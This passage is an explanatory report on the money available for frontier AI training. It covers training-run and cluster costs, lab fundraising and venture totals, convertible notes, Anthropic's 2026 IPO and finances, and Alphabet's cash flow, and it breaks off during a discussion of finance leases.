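# Venture capital, tech-company cash flow and debt markets as measures of the money available for frontier AI training

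## What a training run costs and who pays for it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The handful of companies that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Labs create these models through training runs. In each run, thousands of specialised chips connected in data centres process huge quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. The industry calls the chips' work, and often the chips themselves, "compute".

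Bigger training runs have generally produced better models, so the labs have kept making them bigger. Investors fund them by buying shares in the labs, large technology companies put their earnings into data centres, and lenders finance much of the rest. Newspapers report enormous totals for each source, but most of that money pays for things other than training runs, so the training share has to be separated out.

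### Four sums that all get called the cost of training

The run cost is the cost of the computing time and other inputs that one training run uses. The term usually refers to the final run, which produces the model the lab releases. A lab's research computing for a year includes its final runs, small trial runs, failed attempts, the generation of artificial training data, and models that customers never see. Its total computing bill also includes inference, which means running finished models to answer users. The cluster cost is the price of the chips, buildings and power equipment used for all this computing, which somebody has to pay before the first run starts.

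The figure for OpenAI's training spending in 2024 depends on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate that it spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion assumes that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years, though the reports said only "multiple years". Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only about $500 million of the $5 billion to the final runs of released models. Either $500 million or $5 billion could therefore be a fair figure for training spending, but mistakenly including inference would raise it to nearly $7 billion. OpenAI did not pay the cluster cost, since Microsoft owned the data centres.

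A cluster can cost more than ten times as much as a training run on it, because the cluster remains in use after the run ends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the upfront cost of a typical site with one gigawatt of power for computing equipment, about the scale of the largest projects, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. A separate Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the upfront cost is about $40 billion and the owner recovers it over the working lives of the chips and buildings, a year of the site costs roughly $9 billion, including operating costs and a return on capital. Epoch AI's own model gives $8.5 billion. A run that fills the whole site for four months therefore costs about $3 billion, and a run that uses half the site for the same period costs about $1.5 billion. The rest of the time, the chips run experiments,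 serve customers or train the next model.

The price of a training cluster is easily confused with the cost of developing a model on it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects "investments of hundreds of billions of dollars" for the largest models of 2030, which is the price of the clusters. It projects that developing any one of those models will cost only billions, with the price of the hardware spread over its life. The two amounts are also needed at different times. The $40 billion for the cluster has to be available before training begins, while the $3 billion for the run falls due as the run proceeds, and the company that owes the $3 billion may never have had $40 billion.

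### How researchers estimated run costs

Labs rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders reconstruct it. The main historical attempt is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They took 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each of which had been among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and charged each run for the value its hardware lost while it worked. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on them, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after a year. The hardware part of the run cost is then approximately

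value of one chip at the start × (total chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. A $30,000 chip that spends 100 days on a run adds about $2,600 to the cost. Networking equipment and electricity come on top.

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, twenty times the run cost, excluding the building. Run costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at the rates cloud companies charge for renting chips. This gave a similar growth rate (2.5 a year) but costs about twice as high. They suspected these were overestimates, because most developers own their machines or rent them under private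 deals. Published run costs for the same model can therefore differ twofold depending on the method.

The cost of a training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. In estimates of the full development cost of four models, staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity only 2% to 6%.

If the trend held, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about a billion dollars to train by the start of 2027. That projection is based on models released before 2024, but GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, provides a later check. Epoch AI assumed that its training used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of those ranges give a cost between $400 million and $500 million. Two years of growth at 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $230 million, or $460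 million when doubled to convert to rental prices. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, but it suggests that the trend continued at least into early 2025.

### Experiments and final runs

Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, in the central estimate. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each released model's final run, converted operations into chip-hours by assuming how busy the chips were, and multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price. By this method, final runs came to 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

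Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the period, and Z.ai spent $216 million. MiniMax's higher share also depends on a single video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Still, it seems clear that three companies with little in common all spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than the final runs of released models.

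Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but OpenAI's 2024 figures imply a factor of ten. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues counted only the compute used to develop one model, while Denain and Wu counted all the lab's work in a year, including basic research and work towards models it never released. Experiments may also leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after failed ones, which would make their share of spending larger than their share of computation.

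Funding limits the size of future training runs, but within that limit the size depends on how a lab divides its research computing between experiments and final runs. A lab that spends a tenth of its research computing on final runs could cut back on experiments and triple its largest run without raising more money. A lab could also shift computing from final runs to experiments, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research computing was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

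Newer figures cover total compute spending much better than the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which was split about evenly between research and serving users. If the 2026 total is split the same way, and final training runs still take a tenth of the research half, all of OpenAI's final runs for the year would cost about $2.5 billion. Both assumptions are uncertain, especially the second, because the one-tenth share dates from 2024. But an estimate in the low billions also fits the older trend.

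Anthropic's accounts are more reliable evidence, because the company had to publish them in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, the legally required document for such a sale, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that expense went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers of Claude, Anthropic's model. These figures cover the second and third of the four sums and come from the company's own books, but they do not show how much of the research money went into final training runs.

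Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure then more than doubled. It reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, and rose from 48% to 58% of revenue in a single quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

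Some of the jump came from higher prices, however. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic considerably more than the same computing under its multi-year agreements. Spending can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips a lab has to train on.

### The vocabulary of paying for it

Equity is money an investor gives a company for a share of ownership, with no promise of repayment. The investor gains if the company becomes more valuable and can lose everything if it fails. Venture capital is equity in companies whose shares do not trade on a public exchange. Only newly issued shares bring a company cash. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates the shares the company is selling from those existing holders are selling, for which Anthropic receives nothing.

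Debt is money that a borrower must repay with interest on agreed dates. A borrower who fails to do so is in default. Lenders earn nothing extra if a model succeeds, so they think mainly about the chance of default. They charge for that risk through the spread, the extra interest that a borrower pays above the rate on a government bond of the same length. If the government borrows at 4% and a data-centre company at 6.5%, the spread is 2.5 percentage points. A borrower can reduce the lender's risk by offering collateral, which is property, such as a building or a stock of chips, that the lender may seize and sell after a default.

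Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business produces before it buys buildings and equipment. Capital expenditure is the cash it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $90 billion of capital expenditure has $10 billion of free cash flow. If it raises its capital expenditure to $120 billion, it needs $20 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders.

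None of these measures is the same as profit, and in this industry the difference can be very large. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a loss of about $80 billion, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion. The loss was not a cash expense. It came from revaluing notes the company had issued, because its shares had become more valuable.

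### Three routes from the money to the run

Some AI labs, such as Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, train on chips owned by their parent companies. These parents, Alphabet and Meta, are hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud and data-centre capacity, along with Amazon, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. Each parent funds its capital expenditure from operating cash flow, supplemented by borrowing, and managers then divide the chips between the lab, the company's other products and outside customers. Outsiders can see the capital expenditure but not how the chips are divided, so Epoch AI's chip-users explorer could only place DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

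A lab can rent its hardware instead of buying it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and pay Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave (a specialist cloud company) for time on it. The owner funds the cluster up front, and the lab pays its share over time from revenue and investors' money. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show $34 billion of costs, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Renting lets a lab train on a cluster it could not afford to buy, but its payments must also cover the owner's interest and profit. The same machines appear in two sets of accounts, as an operating cost for the lab and as capital expenditure for the owner.

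A lab can also own its cluster. It then has to fund the whole upfront cost by selling shares, borrowing or using its own earnings, but it pays no rent. Once the $40 billion site in the earlier example is built, running it costs less than $1 billion a year in cash, excluding payments to lenders. Anthropic intends to have some data centres of its own; Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found the plans in its prospectus. Companies also combine owning and renting. SpaceX, which has an AI lab called SpaceXAI, has built data centres quickly and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

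However a run is financed, money can limit it in two ways. Somebody must be willing and able to finance a large enough cluster, and the lab must be able to afford a few months of its use while still paying for experiments, staff and service to its customers. Which published figures can an outsider use to work out how large the next runs can be?

Venture capital, tech-company cash flow and debt markets are weaker evidence of the money available for frontier training than they appear to be. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, but Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs. In its study of 2030, Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier run in 2025 occupied only about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips while it was under way. The largest run could therefore grow for some time even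 if total investment stayed flat, provided that the lab training the model had access to enough of the chips.

Fundraising by the labs is a better measure of the money available for training. Heninger and Kidd (2025) used it in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* to ask whether labs would run out of capital before their revenue caught up. They had to assume that labs spend most of what they raise soon after raising it, which was reasonable on the evidence of the time. That assumption now fits Anthropic badly, because by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand.

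## Money raised by AI labs from investors and customers

Nearly half of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026 came from one round of share sales in May. News reports on such rounds usually give the amount raised and the company's new valuation, but neither number shows how much cash the lab received or when.

### How a large private round works

A private company's pre-money valuation is what the company and its investors agree it is worth before they add new money. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money, and the new investors' share of the company is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, according to the second-quarter edition of *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, a survey of American venture capital (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). The post-money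 valuation was therefore $965 billion, and the new investors got 65 ÷ 965, or 6.7%, of the company.

Funding rounds dilute existing shareholders. They keep their shares, but those shares become a smaller part of the company, so somebody who owned 10% of Anthropic before its $65 billion round owned about 9.3% after it. Dilution is greater when the valuation is lower. Three months earlier, investors had put Anthropic's pre-money valuation at $350 billion, and raising $65 billion at that valuation would have given new investors 15.7% of the company. OpenAI gave up about 14% in March, when it raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, the largest private round ever, according to 虎嗅网's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese survey of American venture investors.

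Stanford and colleagues point out that the published valuation is usually the highest price in the round, and that some investors pay less. Those investors get more shares for their money, so the real dilution is larger than these percentages. The amount raised can also overstate how much money is new. Investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round, so only $50 billion was new. The $15 billion is probably the money that Google ($10 billion) and Amazon ($5 billion) promised Anthropic in April.

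Investors also tend to pay out large rounds in stages. This limits their losses if the lab gets into trouble, and the lab does not have to find a use for all the cash at once. The table shows three cases. The OpenAI figures come from *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, the Google figures from Fortune (2026) and the Amazon figures from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a briefing for investors.

| Promise | Total | Paid at the start | Conditions on the rest |
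|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's round of March 2025 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion due by the end of 2025, including $20 billion that depended on OpenAI restructuring |
| Google to Anthropic, April 2026 | up to $40 billion | $10 billion | Milestones |
| Amazon to Anthropic, April 2026 | up to $25 billion | $5 billion | Commercial milestones |

Google and Amazon promised Anthropic up to $65 billion in April 2026, but less than a quarter of it was due immediately. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus let Google tie its remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. On such terms, a lab may not get the money when sales disappoint, which is when it would need it most.

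The contracts also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 15%. By June, Google held roughly 14%, worth about $135 billion. On those figures, buying another $30 billion of shares at the May valuation would take it above 16%. To invest that much, Google would have to wait for a much higher valuation or invest in some other form, however much cash it had.

A cloud company can also make part of its investment as computing credit, which lets the lab use the company's machines up to a stated value. The lab can use the credit like cash for training runs on those machines, but not to pay salaries or rent a competitor's chips. The credit's value also depends on the price the cloud company charges. If that price is $4 per chip-hour and the lab could rent the same chip elsewhere for $2.50, then $1 billion of credit is worth $625 million in cash. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026)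 reports that cloud credits were a novelty two years earlier but had become increasingly common, and that labs also spend much of their investors' cash on the investors' own cloud services.

### What the venture totals include

American start-ups raised $98.4 billion in about 5,000 deals in the third quarter of 2026, and $515.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. These figures come from the third-quarter *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), produced by the data company PitchBook and the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association. The nine-month total is already 44% above the full-year record, set in 2021. Worldwide, the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the third quarter, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), and the database Crunchbase counted $679 billion for the nine months.

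AI companies took 82.7% of American venture funding through September. Crunchbase put their worldwide share at almost two-thirds for the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The two figures cover different places and months, and the giant funding rounds of the first half raised the American share.

PitchBook counts outside investments in the shares of companies headquartered in the United States. The investor can be anyone, including an individual, a venture fund, a chip company or a foreign government's investment fund. PitchBook includes rounds that mix shares with some debt but records pure loans separately. Those loans came to $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including a $20 billion refinancing for SpaceX.

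These totals omit several of the most important flows of money to frontier labs, including what Alphabet and Meta spend on their own labs. They also exclude what a company raises when it first sells shares to the public. PitchBook counts such a listing as an "exit" for the earlier investors and records the value of the whole company, so SpaceX's June 2026 listing appears as a $1.7 trillion exit, although the sale raised $75 billion.

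Venture capital totals stop counting a lab's funding once the lab is bought or goes public. xAI's last big private round, of $20 billion, is in the totals for the first quarter. In the same quarter SpaceX bought xAI in a deal worth $250 billion, which was the price of existing shares, not new money for training. Since then xAI's money has come through SpaceX, and none of it counts as venture capital. Anthropic left the totals in November, when its shares began trading. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but has put it off until 2027, according to 虎嗅网. Once OpenAI lists, venture totals will include none of the three labs that dominated them in early 2026, and they could fall sharply even as the labs raise more than ever.

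PitchBook and NVCA found that five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 73% of all American venture investment. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the driverless-taxi company Waymo and the data-software company Databricks. According to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026), that quarter alone would have ranked third among full years. Crunchbase found that OpenAI and Anthropic together took 43% of venture funding worldwide in the first half of the year.

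In the third quarter, a record 27 rounds of at least $1 billion made up about a third of the worldwide total, though none was on the scale of Anthropic's May round. Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, a research lab, raised $5 billion each, the data-centre builder Crusoe raised $3.9 billion and the French lab Mistral about $3.5 billion. The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, raised $3 billion. Of these five companies, only Safe Superintelligence and Mistral mainly develop AI models, and each raised less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in May.

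American venture investment fell by 63% between the first quarter and the third, from $267 billion to $98.4 billion, while Anthropic's spending on compute rose sharply. Labs raise money in large, irregular amounts and spend it over years, so venture investment in a quarter is a poor guide to what they can spend on training in that quarter.

### Where the money comes from

Venture funds raise money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families and invest it in start-ups. The amount they raise now falls far short of total start-up investment, according to figures from PitchBook and NVCA. It therefore doesn't limit what AI labs can raise, as it would if venture funds had paid for the large AI rounds.

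| Year | Invested in US start-ups | Raised by US venture funds | Funds raised as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6 billion | $166.7 billion | 46% |
| 2022 | $236.6 billion | $222.4 billion | 94% |
| 2023 | $166.2 billion | $111.1 billion | 67% |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | $115.6 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $319.2 billion | $74.9 billion | 23% |
| 2026, to September | $515.8 billion | $108.5 billion | 21% |

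In the first half of 2026, the largest funding rounds at OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($65 billion) and xAI ($20 billion) totaled $207 billion, nearly twice what all American venture funds combined raised in nine months. Three of the best-known venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, together raised $34.8 billion in the first half, which was almost half of the industry's total but not enough to pay for Anthropic's round.

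A single year's comparison is somewhat unfair, because funds invest over several years and may still hold money from 2022. Totals for the whole table largely avoid that problem. From 2021 to September 2026, American venture funds raised about $800 billion, and American start-ups took in $1.8 trillion. Even if the funds had put every dollar into American start-ups, about $1 trillion must have come from elsewhere. Some of it was money venture funds had raised before 2021, and some came from foreign funds and from growth funds, which PitchBook classes as private equity. But technology companies, asset managers, hedge funds and sovereign funds (investment funds owned by governments) clearly supplied a great deal. NVCA (2026) had already noted their growing share in its yearbook on 2025.

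It is harder to say how much each group supplied. Stanford and colleagues report that "nontraditional" investors, meaning those other than venture funds and similar firms, took part in deals worth $379.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 92% of the total. Corporations took part in deals worth $330.1 billion, and asset managers, hedge funds and sovereign funds in deals worth $325.1 billion. Each figure includes the full value of every round that such an investor joined, however little it contributed. For example, a one-dollar investment by Nvidia would have added OpenAI's entire $122 billion round to the corporate figure. 虎嗅网's statistic that corporate investors account for 87.9% of the value of American AI deals has the same problem.

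Investments by individual companies are firmer evidence. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, invested more than $40 billion in shares of AI companies in the first four months of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. That is more than a third of what all American venture funds raised in nine months.

These other investors explain why an earlier warning about the supply of capital has not come true so far. In September 2025, Heninger and Kidd extended the labs' fundraising trends to July 2027 in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an extrapolation they themselves called reckless. They got $280 billion for OpenAI, $270 billion for Anthropic and $230 billion for xAI, together more than 60% of the $1.2 trillion that American venture firms then managed. The same growth rates imply about $127 billion for OpenAI and $77 billion for Anthropic by July 2026. PitchBook counted $181.9 billion and $124.3 billion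 at the end of June. Both labs were well ahead of the trend because the pool of possible investors was much larger than venture capital, so the $1.2 trillion was not a limit on what they could raise. Heninger and Kidd had already noticed the labs turning to sovereign funds and lenders.

### Convertible notes and the stock market

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If the company fails, the investor has a claim ahead of shareholders. If the company does well, the investor swaps the debt for shares and gains like any other shareholder. Convertible notes appeal to young labs because a lab can raise cash before it and the investor agree on a final share price.

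Amazon used such notes to put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that the notes are now converting into nonvoting preferred stock, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closed. Once the notes convert, Anthropic will never have to repay the $8 billion.

Notes like these caused Anthropic's huge paper loss in the first half of 2026. If a lab borrows $1 billion on a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and those shares rise in value to $5 billion, the lab owes the investor something worth $5 billion and records a $4 billion loss. This kind of loss therefore grows as the lab does better. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company.

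Other notes are much closer to ordinary debt. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, has agreed to $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the balance instead of paying it in cash as it falls due, so $1 billion borrowed this way becomes a debt of about $1.5 billion in five years.

Anthropic then raised money from public investors through an initial public offering on November 19, 2026. It was the largest on record, with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic received only the proceeds from newly issued shares, minus the banks' fees.

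The stock closed its first day up 17%, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the offering was only 5.4% of the company. In May, the company had raised $65 billion by selling 6.7%. At the first-day closing price, the shares sold in the offering would have raised nearly $14 billion more.

A listed company can sell more shares later at the market price, which moves quickly. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that level. At the December 4 price, Anthropic could raise another $81 billion by selling about 3.6% of the company. That price may not last, since only three of the ten largest earlier American technology listings rose in their first year, by Stanford and colleagues' count.

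The amount AI labs can raise by going public also depends on how many new shares investors will buy in one year. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, in an article printed alongside Stanford and colleagues' analysis, estimated that a year as busy as 2021, relative to the size of the market, would mean more than $200 billion of new listings. She expected ordinary listings to raise $60 billion to $70 billion in 2026. Adding SpaceX's $75 billion and Anthropic's $81 billion gives $216 billion to $226 billion, so if her forecast holds, 2026 will match the pace of 2021 before any OpenAI listing. That pace is a past peak and not a hard limit, but OpenAI cannot assume that demand for new shares will be as strong in 2027.

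### Money from customers

A lab doesn't have to repay revenue or give up equity to get it. But revenue must first cover salaries, the cost of serving customers and other running costs, and only what is left can fund research and training.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was almost half as much again as the $11.6 billion of the previous quarter, and about twelve times the $1.4 billion of the third quarter of 2025. The company's operating expenses, which include computing for research and training, were $17.5 billion. This left an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Revenue covered about 97% of operating expenses, so Anthropic needed little money from investors for them.

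Even the small loss overstates the cash shortfall. Nolan reported that the expenses included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's own adjusted figure, which also excludes share-based pay, was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. That adjustment is reasonable for measuring available cash, but paying staff in shares still dilutes the other owners.

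Revenue growth slowed to 47% in the quarter, from 144% in the previous one, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term computing. A lab that depends on customers has to keep prices well above the cost of serving them, but its competitors have a strong incentive to cut their own prices.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly from revaluing convertible notes. For the first nine months of the year, Anthropic lost $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, including a $94 billion accounting adjustment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The other losses, about $10 billion, must come from the first quarter or from non-operating items such as interest, because the operating results of the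 second and third quarters nearly cancel out. The revaluations should largely end once the notes have become shares, and Mowshowitz argues that in practice they already have.

At the end of September, before its share offering, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70 billion of spending commitments that fall due within a year. That total is more useful for estimating what the company can spend on training than the $23.3 billion, which is almost irrelevant.

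OpenAI's position is less clear, because it has not published accounts of this kind. It had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and projected $12.7 billion for 2025, when its reported costs were $34 billion. On those figures, investors covered well over half of its costs. Many later reports give annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve or the latest quarter's by four. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the past year's revenue. S&P Global puts OpenAI's annual revenue at $20 billion "in early 2025", which does not fit the company's projection and is probably a run rate from later that year.

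PitchBook (2026), an analysts' note, gives the ratio of each lab's revenue run rate to the capital it has raised, which allows a rough estimate of run rates in mid-2026. The ratio was 0.37 for Anthropic and 0.16 for OpenAI. OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion, which implies a run rate of about $29 billion if PitchBook used a similar capital figure. The same calculation for Anthropic gives $47 billion, which matches the run rate the company had stated. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) pointed to a further weakening, although revenue would still be rising if its growth rate were stagnating.

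PitchBook calls the ratio a measure of "capital efficiency" and writes that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion. This is misleading because by October Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of what it had raised, so its revenue per dollar used up was many times higher than the ratio implies.

Revenue projections have also been unreliable. In 2025 Anthropic projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its high case. It took in almost $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Using those projections to estimate the money Anthropic had available for training would have given a figure that was far too low. The same method could now easily give one that is too high for a lab whose growth is slowing.

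### Why shareholders pay for research, and what limits them

Nobody knows before a training run whether the model will be good enough to sell. Suppose a run costs $3 billion and has a 25% chance of adding $40 billion to the lab's value, and otherwise adds nothing. Its expected value is $10 billion, so it is worth funding for shareholders, even though they will usually lose the $3 billion. A lender who financed the run at 9% would collect $270 million a year if it succeeded and might lose everything if it failed, which is why lenders prefer to finance buildings and chips. Equity never has to be repaid, so a failed run does not by itself put a lab into default.

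Most investors lose money. S&P Global found that nine of the 14 leading generative AI start-ups of early 2024 had stalled by early 2026. Among the ten best funded, three had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff to a larger company or been left with little of their former business. Investors accept those odds for the chance of owning part of a company as successful as Anthropic, so they need to believe that a lab could still reach that level.

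S&P Global also wrote in February that equity had become "prohibitively expensive and dilutive" for the labs. Anthropic's next two share sales suggest otherwise, since it raised more money each time for a smaller part of the company. The claim may still hold for labs whose valuations are not rising. If investors valued a lab at $1 trillion before each round, and it needed $100 billion this year and its needs tripled each year, it would sell 9% of itself this year, 23% next year and 47% the year after. Labs' compute budgets have been growing at about that pace, so a lab that relies on selling new shares needs its valuation to grow at a similar rate. Dilution threatens founders' control less than these percentages suggest, at least at Anthropic, where a special class of shares lets the founders largely keep control of the company.

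Investors can also run short of cash while their holdings are valuable on paper. At the end of September, American venture investors held stakes in 992 private companies worth at least $1 billion each, with a combined value of $5.7 trillion, but only 18 venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter. Pension funds and endowments that have received little cash from their old investments are cautious about making new ones. The SpaceX and Anthropic listings should eventually release a lot of cash, but early investors generally must wait several months to sell, and share prices may change considerably in that time.

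Technology companies do not depend on such sales, which is one reason they have become so important to the labs. But they cannot spend the same money on both a stake in a lab and chips for their own data centres. Corporations joined only 21.1% of American venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, and Stanford and colleagues report that many are keeping their cash to cover their own rising AI costs.

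## Cash flow of the large technology companies

In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of $26 billion but spent $9 billion more cash than its business produced. Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of earnings and return the rest to shareholders, but at most of them, spending on AI has outgrown earnings.

### From revenue to free cash flow at Alphabet

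Alphabet's revenue for the quarter was $127.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Running the business cost $87.0 billion, leaving operating income of $40.6 billion. Tax, an $8.7 billion loss on investments and some smaller items reduced that to a net profit of $26.5 billion. The table starts from that profit and shows the cash flows, using figures from Alphabet's results (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). "Other adjustments" is the remainder.

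| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net profit | 26.5 |
| Depreciation of buildings and equipment | +8.4 |
| Staff pay in the form of shares | +8.6 |
| Losses on investments | +9.0 |
| Other adjustments | +7.2 |
| Cash absorbed by inventory, customers' unpaid bills, tax payments and similar items | −17.4 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **42.3** |
| Capital expenditure | −51.4 |
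| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |

Depreciation is the part of an asset's price that a company counts as a cost in each period of the asset's working life. Alphabet paid for its servers when it bought them, so the later charges reduce its profit without using cash. Share-based pay and paper losses on investments have the same effect. The $17.4 billion, by contrast, used cash but did not reduce profit.

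That item explains how operating cash flow could fall 13% from a year earlier while operating income rose 30%. In the third quarter of 2025, the same movements had added $3.8 billion. Without such movements, Alphabet's free cash flow in the latest quarter would have been about $8.4 billion, so one negative quarter may only reflect the timing of payments. But some of the outflow was probably AI spending. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, while it was selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. Alphabet counts chips it makes for sale as inventory and chips for its own data centres as capital expenditure.

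Timing does not explain the longer trend well. In the next table, the operating cash flows for the three middle quarters are calculated from Alphabet's published totals and free cash flow.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.5 billion |
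| Q1 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $39.0 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Capital expenditure more than doubled in a year, while operating cash flow did not grow. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), so it has $63 billion to $73 billion left to spend in the fourth quarter. Even if operating cash flow matches the $52.4 billion of a year earlier, free cash flow for the quarter will be between −$11 billion and −$21 billion.

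### What the capital expenditure figure covers

Capital expenditure usually leaves out much of what a company leases. Under a finance lease, a company rents equipment for most of its useful life, and accounting rules treat the lease much like a purchase with a loan. The company gets the machines immediately but pays little at the start.

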